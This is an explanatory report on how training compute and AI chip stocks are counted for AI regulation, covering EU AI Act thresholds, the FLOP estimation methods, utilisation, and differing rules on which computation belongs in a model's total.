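# How compute thresholds and chip stocks are counted and reported for AI governance

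## What is counted, and how a total can mislead

Governments that regulate advanced AI rely partly on two numbers: the computation a developer used to train a model, and the AI chips (processors built for training and running such models) that a company or country holds. The European Union's AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, places extra duties on developers whose models pass a set amount of training computation. The United States restricts exports of the fastest chips. Whoever reports either number has to add it up from parts, and the total depends on which parts they include, which unit they convert to and which date they use. Even if every part is correct, the total can fail to match any real amount of computation or stock of chips.

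### Operations, rates, stocks and flows

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. A total in FLOP measures work done, while FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. The difference is like that between the distance a car has covered and its speed. People easily confuse the two measures because their abbreviations look alike.

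The Nvidia H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers under the AI Act, lists the chip's peak speed as 989 teraFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip would perform about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds). Real chips perform far fewer because they spend part of the day waiting for data or for one another. The Commission's formula therefore multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use and the peak speed by the utilisation, which is the share of the peak that the work achieves. Its examples assume a utilisation of 50%, which brings the day's total down to about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an older Nvidia A100 running for a week would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They leave out utilisation, so their figure is an upper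 limit.

Even a peak speed can mislead unless the conditions it applies to are stated. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, which lists specifications for users of its computing cluster, gives 1,979 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips zeros. Without sparsity the speed halves, which gives the Commission's figure of 989. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, also gives 1,979, but for 8-bit numbers without sparsity, which the chip handles twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

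Suppose a second H100 arrives at noon and starts work immediately. The two chips in the room at midnight are a stock, which is counted at an instant. The one chip that arrived during the day is a flow, which is counted over a span of time. The room's combined speed doubled at noon; speed, like a stock, is measured at an instant. The chips did one and a half chip-days of work that day, or about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 50% utilisation. All four measures describe the same room on the same day, but adding any two of them would be meaningless.

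### Why regulators count computation and chips

Regulators count training computation largely because a developer can estimate it before training and calculate it before release. Testing what a model can do requires a finished model, but the number of operations follows from the model's design and the amount of training data. Developers settle both beforehand, and they plan carefully anyway when a run costs millions of dollars. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can check the figure, because a cloud company that rents out chips can monitor how much a customer uses them without seeing the training data or the model's design.

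The figure is also somewhat related to what regulators worry about. More training computation tends to produce a model that predicts its data better, and better prediction usually goes with greater ability. But Heim and Koessler describe computation as an imperfect guide to prediction error, prediction error as an imperfect guide to capability, and capability as an imperfect guide to risk. They want regulators to use computation only as an initial filter to select models for closer study. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, finds that one of these relationships has weakened. Developers once gained most of a model's ability in pre-training, the long first stage of training on a large body of data, but they now gain more of it afterwards. Both teams also concede that there is no standard method for measuring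 training computation.

One reason to count chips is that large training runs need so many of them. At the pace above, one H100 would need roughly 640 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Developers reach it in weeks by using thousands of chips. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares the 800 processors used for a Google model in 2016 with the 16,384 H100s Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Washington policy institute IAPS, using more chips accounts for an estimated 40% of the growth in training computation, longer runs for about 33% and faster chips for about 27%.

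Chips are also hard to hide and easy to withhold. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that anyone can copy data or an algorithm once it is public, whereas a chip sits in one building, draws power there and serves one user at a time. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones. (Lennart Heim is an author of this work and of both studies of thresholds, so their agreement counts for less than three separate voices would.)

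Sastry and colleagues distinguish the number of chips in a cluster from the amount of compute used in a training run. The chips determine which training runs the cluster could carry out. For example, 16,384 H100s at 50% utilisation would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about a fortnight. But a chip count doesn't establish that such a run took place, because the cluster might have spent that fortnight answering users' questions.

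### Who produces the figures

Developers know the most about their own training runs but publish little. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found no public information about the chips used to train more than 40% of them. The sample includes only models whose developers chose to share them. When a leading company does disclose something, it may use an inconvenient unit. OpenAI reported its total capacity as electrical power, 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later, so analysts who want a chip count have to estimate it from those figures.

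Chip companies report revenue to investors but do not consistently report chip counts. Nvidia has disclosed the most about its unit numbers. Analysts estimate the rest from revenue, prices and press reports. The largest public effort is probably Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that gives a range for most of its estimates. The top of a typical range is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI trusts its Nvidia figures most and its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips least.

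Governments hold a different kind of record. US exporters file the details of each shipment electronically before the goods leave. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, can see these filings but the public cannot. An outside analyst and an official may therefore work on the same question, each using records the other has never seen.

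### Three counting faults

Each of these producers counts for its own purpose, and problems arise when someone combines the results. Three faults cause many of these problems.

The crudest mistake is to add or compare quantities of different kinds, such as a stock and a flow, chips in use and chips on order, or chips that a company owns and chips that it rents. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's tally, lists 100,128 chips of Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell generation in operation, 308,640 that companies are still installing and 1.66 million that they have only announced. It keeps the three apart and notes that under 5% of the pipeline is running. Quoting the sum as "two million chips" would overstate the number in operation about twentyfold. Mixing owned and rented chips can also inflate a total. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*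 explains, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, so a list that adds their chips to those of the cloud companies will count many chips twice.

Inconsistent rules about which items to include in a total are harder to spot, because the totals have the same name. For training computation, Heim and Koessler recommend counting pre-training alone, while the Commission also counts later training and, in many cases, the computation used to generate artificial training data. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the computation for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, went into the later stages, which a count of pre-training alone would leave out. *Measuring Training Compute*, a set of recommendations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, excludes any version of a model that the developer tried and dropped. Honest differences in what is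 included affect chip totals too. Epoch AI counts chips from five large designers once they are ready to install, whether or not anyone has switched them on, and does not subtract chips that have gone out of service. An operator who lists only working chips will arrive at a smaller number for the same hardware.

Reporting periods can also distort a total. The financial quarters of Nvidia and of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, do not line up with the calendar. Epoch AI converts them to calendar periods by assuming that sales ran at a constant rate within each financial quarter, and acknowledges that this is slightly off while sales are growing. The faster sales grow, the more a one-month shift changes the total. According to *AI chips*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth were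 smooth, a three-month window that opened one month later would contain about 8% more computing power. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, and at that pace the same shift would add roughly 26%.

### One warehouse, three totals

In this invented example, a warehouse holds 7,000 AI chips on 31 January, all of the same model and all running. Suppliers deliver 1,000 more of that model in February, 2,000 in March and 2,000 in April, and none after that. No chip ever leaves. On 31 March, staff have yet to unpack 1,000 of the new chips. Three people each report accurately on the warehouse.

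| Who reports | What they count | Date or period | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Chips delivered | Financial quarter, 1 February to 30 April | 5,000 |
| The operator | Chips installed and running | 31 March | 9,000 |
| A customs official | Every chip in the building, boxed or not | 30 June | 12,000 |

The sum is 26,000, more than twice the number of chips that have ever been in the warehouse. It has all three faults. The supplier's figure is a flow, while the others are stocks. The operator leaves out boxed chips, but the official includes them. The three reports also refer to three different times. The figures are consistent once the dates and counting rules are known. The 9,000 chips running on 31 March, the 1,000 in boxes and the 2,000 delivered in April add up to the official's 12,000.

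Readers are more likely to misuse that table by checking one report against another than by adding up the figures. No chips are missing from the warehouse, but comparing the reports can make it seem that 2,000 are. Subtracting the operator's 9,000 from the official's 12,000 suggests that the warehouse gained 3,000 chips in the spring, while the supplier says it delivered 5,000. In a country under export controls, that difference looks like smuggling. However, 3,000 of the 5,000 had been delivered by the end of March, before the period the subtraction covers, so only 2,000 arrived during it. The other 1,000 chips in the apparent gain were already in the building, in boxes.

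Real smuggling differs because it involves deception. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men with ties to Super Micro, a server maker, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used replica servers that did not work, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already shipped to China. An inspector can expose the replicas by testing them, but testing would not close the gap in the warehouse. Closing that gap requires asking each reporter what they counted and when.

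Random measurement error differs from a counting fault. An analyst who estimates the number of chips from revenue and a guessed price will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, and over many independent estimates these errors partly cancel. A counting fault shifts the total in the same direction each time. For example, an operator who leaves out boxed chips leaves them out of every report. Adding a margin of error does not correct the fault, because a margin describes uncertainty about the size of a specific quantity, and the total of 26,000 does not measure one, even with a margin of plus or minus a fifth.

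Heim and Koessler argue that the exact method of measuring pre-training is not critical, because the computation used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That seems right for a model far above or below a legal limit, but it does not hold for one close to the limit. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer who reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the limit. Disagreement about what to include adds further uncertainty.

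A share can also mislead if the part and the whole are counted differently. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself. An analyst who took China's holdings from import records, which omit those chips, and the world total from a source that includes them would get a lower share, even if both sources were accurate.

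As Avellar and Grunewald point out, an inspector who checks a declared inventory against export records is comparing the stock on one day with shipments accumulated over years. The inspector has to adjust both to the same date and counting rule before a gap counts as evidence. That requires a dated inventory, which the general US record-keeping rules for exports do not require. However, certain data centres that the Bureau has approved in advance must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

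## Estimating the compute of one training run

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out two ways to estimate the operations in a training run. The hardware method uses the chips and how long they ran, and the architecture method uses the size of the model and the amount of data. Developers may use either, or another method if it is accurate enough. Each method multiplies its inputs together, but several of the inputs have more than one plausible value, and picking the wrong one can double the estimate or, for some models, multiply it by thirty.

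### The hardware method

The formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, or the share of that speed achieved.

The Commission applies the formula to a language model that it calls Model H. According to the model card, the fact sheet that developers publish with a model, training took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. That one figure replaces both N and L, because 370 chips running for 1,000 hours do as much as 3,700 chips running for 100. Multiplying by 3,600 gives 1.33 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. At 989 teraFLOP/s, the chips could have performed 1.32 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, and at the Commission's assumed utilisation of 50% they performed about 6.6 × 10²³. (The Commission prints 6.5, apparently because someone cut off the next digit instead of rounding.)

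Most developers change the number of chips during a run. The Commission tells them to split the run into periods with a constant number of chips, calculate the compute for each period and add up the results. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thomson*, a technical report from the information company Thomson Reuters, for two models that they built on existing ones. The first stage of the smaller model used 128 Nvidia B200 chips for 339,984 seconds, or about four days. At a peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s per chip and a utilisation of 85%, that comes to 8.3 × 10²² FLOP, about half of the model's total of 1.63 × 10²³. The later stages used between 16 and 176 chips, at utilisations from 35% to 66%.

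### The architecture method

The second formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model processes during training.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, consists mostly of large grids of parameters. To process one token, the chips multiply each parameter by a number and add the product to a running sum. This "forward pass" therefore takes two operations per parameter, or about 2P per token. The training software then compares the model's prediction with the correct token and works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This "backward pass" takes about 4P operations per token, because it needs two multiply-adds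 per parameter: one to calculate the parameter's own adjustment and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. Together, the two passes take about 6P operations per token.

The same breakdown applies when developers freeze part of a model and train only the rest. According to Erben and colleagues, a frozen parameter requires four operations per token instead of six. The chips still pass the error back through it but do not calculate an adjustment to it.

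The Commission's example Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹², or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The number of tokens, D, includes repeats. Training Model G, another of the Commission's examples, took 164 passes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion. Using the dataset's size for D would make the estimate 164 times too small.

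The formula leaves out some of the compute used in attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in the same text. This part uses no parameters, and it grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that, for a transformer of standard proportions, the ratio of this extra compute to the 6PD figure is the text length divided by twelve times the model's width, which is the number of values the model uses to represent one token. For a hypothetical model with a width of 4,096, the extra compute is 4% of the 6PD figure on texts of 2,000 tokens and more than two and a half times that figure on texts of 131,000 tokens.

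The Commission includes a test for when developers can ignore the compute used by attention, but a footnote misstates it by comparing a twelfth of the text length with the model's number of parameters instead of its width. A model with a billion parameters easily passes that version even on texts of a million tokens, so a developer who trains mainly on very long texts could wrongly leave attention out of the estimate.

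So far, the omission has usually been small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. Only about 5% of that training used texts of 131,000 tokens. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, so the simple formula would narrowly fail its standard here. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training, uses a multiplier of 6 as its baseline but reports that the true value usually lies between 5 and 8.

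### Which parameters to count

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, or "experts". The parameters used to process a given token are called active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and 17 trillion training tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives an estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Counting all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 31 times as much, and put the model above the threshold.

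The lower figure is correct because the idle experts perform no operations. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Erben and colleagues count only active parameters, as do Chen and colleagues, who followed the Commission's annex for a mixture-of-experts model.

Software can still use the wrong parameter count. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, describes a tool that uses the active parameter count but substitutes the total if nobody has entered the active number. With Trinity Large the mistake would be obvious, because a true utilisation of 20% would appear as more than 600%. With a model that has twice as many total parameters as active ones, the same 20% would appear as 40%, which looks normal.

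Even in a dense model, some parameters are not used in arithmetic. A language model begins by looking up each token in a table of starting values, called an embedding, and a lookup involves no multiplication. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan's team left embeddings out of its parameter count, while the later Chinchilla study included them. The choice matters most for small models, where the table holds a large share of the parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database, counts the operations in the original 2017 transformer layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Putting all 213 million parameters into the simple formula would give 9.6 × 10¹⁸, or 38% more, largely because 62 million of them are in lookup tables.

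### What counts as one operation

The factor of 6 counts a multiply-add as two operations. Chips can do both in a single instruction, and some developers report their totals in multiply-adds. The multiplier is then 3, and the total for Model A drops to 3.8 × 10²² for the same amount of work. Epoch AI doubles such totals before entering them in its database, because chip makers count a multiply-add as two operations when they state peak speeds. A developer who counted it as one in the architecture method and then used a manufacturer's peak speed in the hardware method would find a twofold gap between the two estimates, caused only by the difference in counting.

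The Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever the number format, even though chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Erben and colleagues explain that, of two models trained with the same number of operations, the one trained in 32 bits performs only marginally better than the one trained in 16. Regulators count operations as a rough guide to what a model can do, which the extra bits barely change. If an 8-bit operation counted as half of a 16-bit one, a developer could switch formats and halve its reported total while ending up with much the same model. The format still matters in the hardware method, but only because H must be the peak speed for the format the run used.

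The case for equal counting is weaker for extreme formats. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with very simple one-bit operations, and suggest that its multiplier could fall from 6 to about 0.16. They get this figure by dividing 6 by the roughly 38-fold energy saving. This is hard to reconcile with their own rule, because the calculation weights operations by energy use, and an addition that uses little energy is still an operation. In the same passage, they also recommend counting the operations the chips actually perform, which seems better.

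### Matching the peak speed to the utilisation

H and U must be based on the same peak speed. If the Model H calculation used the H100's sparse peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s but kept utilisation at 50%, the result would double to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Utilisation measured against the sparse peak would be 25%, which would leave the original estimate unchanged. The mismatch occurs when someone takes the speed from a product page and the utilisation from a paper that used the dense peak.

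Outside analysts often have to guess which of a chip's peak speeds applies to a training run. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model that trained for a week on a single chip. Its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits for AI arithmetic, which could change the estimate fourfold.

Utilisation is usually the least certain factor. Erben and colleagues put the typical range for language models at 20% to 60%, and Epoch AI puts it at 30% to 50% for large runs. Some developers report figures outside both ranges. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pre-training during steady running, 18% including the slow periods after restarts, and 13.7% for a later stage with longer texts. Compared with the 18% figure, the Commission's assumption of 50% would have overstated the pre-training total 2.8-fold. An assumed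 figure can also give a much lower total. Chen and colleagues' estimate for their larger model, which uses utilisation measured stage by stage on the smaller one, is about 2.2 times what a uniform 30% would give.

U and L must also cover the same period. For Beam's pre-training, multiplying the steady 21% by a duration that includes the restarts would overstate the total by about a sixth. Restarts do not always have such a large effect. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware failures about every three hours lowered Llama 3's utilisation by only about 1%.

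Engineers use "utilisation" for two different measures. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines model FLOP utilisation (MFU) as the tokens processed per second, times the operations that each token requires, divided by peak speed. Monitoring software often displays "GPU utilisation", which is closer to the share of time that a chip is busy. That share can stay high even when the chip does little arithmetic because it is waiting for data from memory. The formula requires MFU. The Commission asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without defining it, so developers could report the busy-time measure instead. The 85% that Chen and colleagues report for their first stage would be extraordinarily high as MFU but ordinary as a share of busy time. If it is a busy-time reading, their total is too high.

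### Recomputed activations

During the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate results, called activations, which the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard many of them and recompute them during the backward pass. Recomputing all of them amounts to a second forward pass, which raises the compute per token by about a third, from 6P to about 8P.

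The Commission lets developers leave this extra work out. The Frontier Model Forum also excludes it, on the grounds that the repeated operations only replace information the chips could have stored and do not make the model more capable. If these operations were counted, a developer with less memory would report a larger total than one with more memory who trained an identical model.

The architecture method automatically excludes recomputation. Whether the hardware method does depends on how the developer measured utilisation. MFU excludes recomputation because its numerator includes only the operations that the model requires, while counters built into the chip register every operation, including repeated ones. In a hypothetical run with full recomputation, a counter might show 40% utilisation when the MFU was 30%. A developer using the counter's figure would have to multiply it by 6/8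 before reporting.

The numerator of MFU normally comes from the architecture formula, so putting MFU into the hardware formula cancels out the number of chips and the peak speed and leaves 6PD again. The two methods then always agree, even if P is wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) warns that engineers derive these operation counts by hand and must update them for each new architecture, and that the counts can become wrong without anyone noticing. It proposes estimating utilisation from hardware counters instead. That would make the hardware estimate a real check on the architecture estimate, provided the developer subtracts recomputation.

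### Mixed hardware

If a run used several types of chip, the Commission tells developers to average their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type, and multiply by the average utilisation. The result can be wrong when the types differ in utilisation as well as speed.

Suppose a cluster contains equal numbers of H100s and older A100s, all running for the same time, with the H100s reaching 40% of their peak and the A100s 50%. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives the A100's peak as 312 teraFLOP/s.

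| Chip | Peak (teraFLOP/s) | Utilisation | Achieved speed (teraFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 40% | 395.6 |
| A100 | 312 | 50% | 156.0 |
| Average | 650.5 | 45% | 275.8 |

The chips achieve 275.8 teraFLOP/s on average. Multiplying the average peak by the average utilisation gives 650.5 × 0.45, or 292.7 teraFLOP/s, which is about 6% too high. This method gives the A100s' higher utilisation the same weight as the H100s', although the A100s do much less of the computation. If the H100s had run at 50% and the A100s at 40%, the result would have been about 5% too low. Calculating each type separately and adding the results avoids this error, as does weighting the average utilisation by peak speed, which gives 42.4% here instead of 45%.

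### When the two methods disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 pairs of estimates for models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough to apply both. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work that found agreement within a factor of two even when analysts had to guess some inputs. The sample is small, and developers who publish that much about their training may not be typical.

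Specialists disagree about which method is better. Epoch AI prefers counting operations from the architecture, because hardware estimates usually rest on an assumed utilisation. The Frontier Model Forum also considers the architecture method more precise. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique, and does not require developers to reveal their design or the size of their dataset. The disagreement is partly due to who is making the estimate. Epoch AI works from outside and often has to guess the utilisation, which a developer can look up in its own records.

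Erben and colleagues also propose that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use an average of the two. The body of their study specifies the geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates multiplied together, but its annex says harmonic mean, which is two divided by the sum of the estimates' reciprocals. This looks like a slip, and the choice of mean makes little difference at the average gap between estimates. If the lower estimate is 1 and the higher 1.4, the geometric mean is 1.18 and the harmonic mean 1.17. With a wider gap, the choice could determine whether a model exceeds a threshold. For example, if the estimates were 6 × 10²⁴ and 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the geometric mean would be 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the EU's limit, and the harmonic mean would be 9 × 10²⁴, below it.

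Averaging makes sense if both estimates are approximations with separate errors, but it works badly if one contains a mistake. If a developer of Trinity Large got the hardware estimate right but used total parameters in the other estimate, the geometric mean would be about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than five times the true amount. Erben and colleagues say that a large gap should prompt a closer look, and finding its cause seems more useful than averaging the estimates. The Commission did not adopt the proposal and accepts a single estimate.

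### The 30% margin

The Commission lets developers use their best judgement to decide whether an estimate falls within the 30% margin, but they must document their method, assumptions and uncertainty. The margin exists because precise figures are hard to get, particularly before training has finished.

Because the margin is a percentage of the reported figure, a developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which extends above the 10²⁵ limit. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, an estimate can meet the Commission's accuracy rule without showing whether the model is above or below the limit. Outside that range, the margin is too small for the true value to be on the other side of the limit from the reported one.

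The margin is hard to meet for anyone who has to assume a utilisation rate. Someone who picks 40% because the usual range is 30% to 50% could be off by a quarter in either direction, which is just within the margin. If the range is 20% to 60%, they could be off by half, which is outside it. Outsiders' estimates are even less precise. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three.

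The 30% rule also limits how far apart two acceptable estimates of the same run can be. The true value can be at most 1.3 times the lower estimate and at least 0.7 times the higher one, so if the estimates differ by a factor of more than about 1.86, at least one of them breaks the rule. The 23 pairs that Erben and colleagues compared had an average gap of 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some of them almost certainly differed by more than 1.86.

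## Deciding which computation belongs in the total

Both estimation methods start from a training run that has already been chosen. Developers also use computation to generate training data, train helper models, try designs that fail and test the resulting model. Including or excluding this additional computation can change a model's total fourfold, far more than the choice between the two methods usually does.

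The AI Act settles little about which computation to count. Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, defines cumulative training computation as covering "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller and more specific dataset) and the generation of synthetic data (training data produced by a model). In the annex to its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. A failed experiment fits the recital's wording better than the annex's, because the developer intended it to improve the model but it contributed nothing.

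The annex also gives "training compute" two meanings. For a model without systemic risk, it means only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, or when a developer is assessing whether a model has it, the term means the cumulative amount, which includes compute for tasks such as generating synthetic data. A developer can therefore report two correct figures for the same model. Suppose a small model used 8 × 10²² FLOP to update its parameters and 4 × 10²² to generate private training data. Its training compute is 8 × 10²² FLOP in the first sense and 1.2 × 10²³ in the second. The Commission treats 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose and uses the first sense for this test, so this model is below that level.

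### Five rules side by side

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes the widest rule, under which developers would count everything they spend on a project except open resources obtained free from others and work done only to reduce risks to society.

Erben and colleagues also start from a presumption that computation counts, but they test each item. An item counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs that are specific to the model and depend on the model's current state. Developers may skip detailed tracking of minor items that together make up less than 20% of the total.

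The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 brief is much shorter. It covers discarded versions and combined models but does not mention synthetic data or the helper models used in training. Epoch AI uses its rule for a different purpose, to compare hundreds of models in a database using mostly public information.

None of these groups is fully independent. The Forum represents companies whose models regulators would count. Schreier works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation and funds his two co-authors. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, is one of Erben's co-authors, which may help explain why both rules leave out synthetic data.

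In the table, "implied" marks items that a source does not name but that its general rule seems to settle. The first column uses the cumulative meaning of training compute.

| Item | Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | In | In | In | In | In |
| Fine-tuning | In | In | In (implied) | In, unless it only reduces risk | In, or in a separate column |
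| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | In (implied) | In if they depend on the model's current state | Not addressed | In (implied) | In (implied) |
| Private synthetic data | In | Out if reusable | Not addressed | In | Out |
| Public synthetic data | Out | Out if reusable | Not addressed | Out if obtained free from others | Out |
| Discarded samples | In, for private data | Out (implied) | Not addressed | In (implied) | Out (implied) |
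| Training a teacher model | Out | Out if the teacher no longer changes | Not addressed | In, unless it is someone else's open model | Out (implied) |
| Training a reward model | Out | Out if the reward model no longer changes | Not addressed | In (implied) | Out (implied) |
| Merged models | In | In, with any shared base counted once | In if developers train them further together | In, unless open (implied) | In |
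| Failed experiments | Out | Out | Out | In | Not addressed |
| Evaluations | Out | Out (implied) | Not addressed | In, unless they only reduce risk | Not addressed |

Epoch AI has two entries for fine-tuning because it has described its practice in two ways. According to its database documentation, fine-tuning compute is recorded in a separate column. But in a 2025 article written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI describes its totals as the sum of pre-training and post-training, which includes fine-tuning.

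### One model, three totals

In this hypothetical ledger, a company abandons some exploratory runs, then trains a language model with private synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The model also learns from a larger "teacher" model that the company trained earlier.

| Item | FLOP | Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 × 10²⁴ | In | In | In |
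| Private synthetic data | 2 × 10²⁴ | In | Out | In |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | In | In | In |
| Exploratory runs | 3 × 10²⁴ | Out | Out | In |
| Training the teacher | 2 × 10²⁵ | Out | Out | In |
| Total | | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 8.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.35 × 10²⁵ |

The same model is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations under two of the rules and below it under the third. The totals are based on the assumptions that other developers could reuse the synthetic data, that the teacher model had stopped changing before the new model learned from it, and that none of the computation was done only to reduce risk.

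The Forum's brief doesn't make clear whether the model exceeds the limit. If reinforcement learning counts, the total is 8.5 × 10²⁴ without the synthetic data and 1.05 × 10²⁵ with it. Epoch AI would record 8.5 × 10²⁴ if it followed the description in its article, or 7 × 10²⁴ in the main column if it treated reinforcement learning as fine-tuning.

The Commission's total exceeds the limit by only 5%, much less than the 30% error the Commission allows. Casper and colleagues' total, most of which comes from the teacher model, is so far above the limit that no plausible estimation error would bring it below.

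### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout. Generating a rollout requires only forward passes, so it takes about 2P operations per token instead of the 6P needed for learning. If the model learns once from every rollout, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. If the developer discards nine rollouts in ten, generation takes 20P operations for every 6P of learning, or 77% of the total. A developer who applied the 6PD formula only to the tokens that the model learned from would leave out all of the generation.

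Erben and colleagues give a more extreme example. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, it searched many possible continuations to improve its choice, then trained on the improved choice. The search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move, about 540 times the 10¹¹ FLOP used to learn from the move. A total that covered only the learning would therefore include less than 0.2% of the computation.

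Erben and colleagues count the search because of their second question. The positions were useful for training because they reflected how well the program played at the time, and they would have been much less useful to a different program. The EU's rules for general-purpose models don't cover Go programs, but language models increasingly learn in a similar way.

The Commission's narrower meaning of training compute is also ambiguous in this example. Erben and colleagues describe self-play as "directly contributing to parameter updates", but the Commission uses the same phrase without explaining whether it covers generated attempts. For a program like AlphaGo Zero, counting them changes the total by a factor of more than 500. The cumulative meaning is clearer. The annex doesn't mention rollouts, but the general rule includes them because they contribute to the model's capabilities.

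Erben and colleagues say that they have limited insight into the reinforcement learning developers currently use to improve reasoning, and that they would need more technical detail to give definitive guidance. They also allow developers to leave out outputs that never feed into an update, which presumably includes discarded attempts.

How much this matters depends on reinforcement learning's share of training compute. According to Epoch AI's joint article, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of total training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act. The article estimates that the extra training behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, used less than 10% of the pre-training compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. It puts reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at one-fifth of the base model's pre-training compute.

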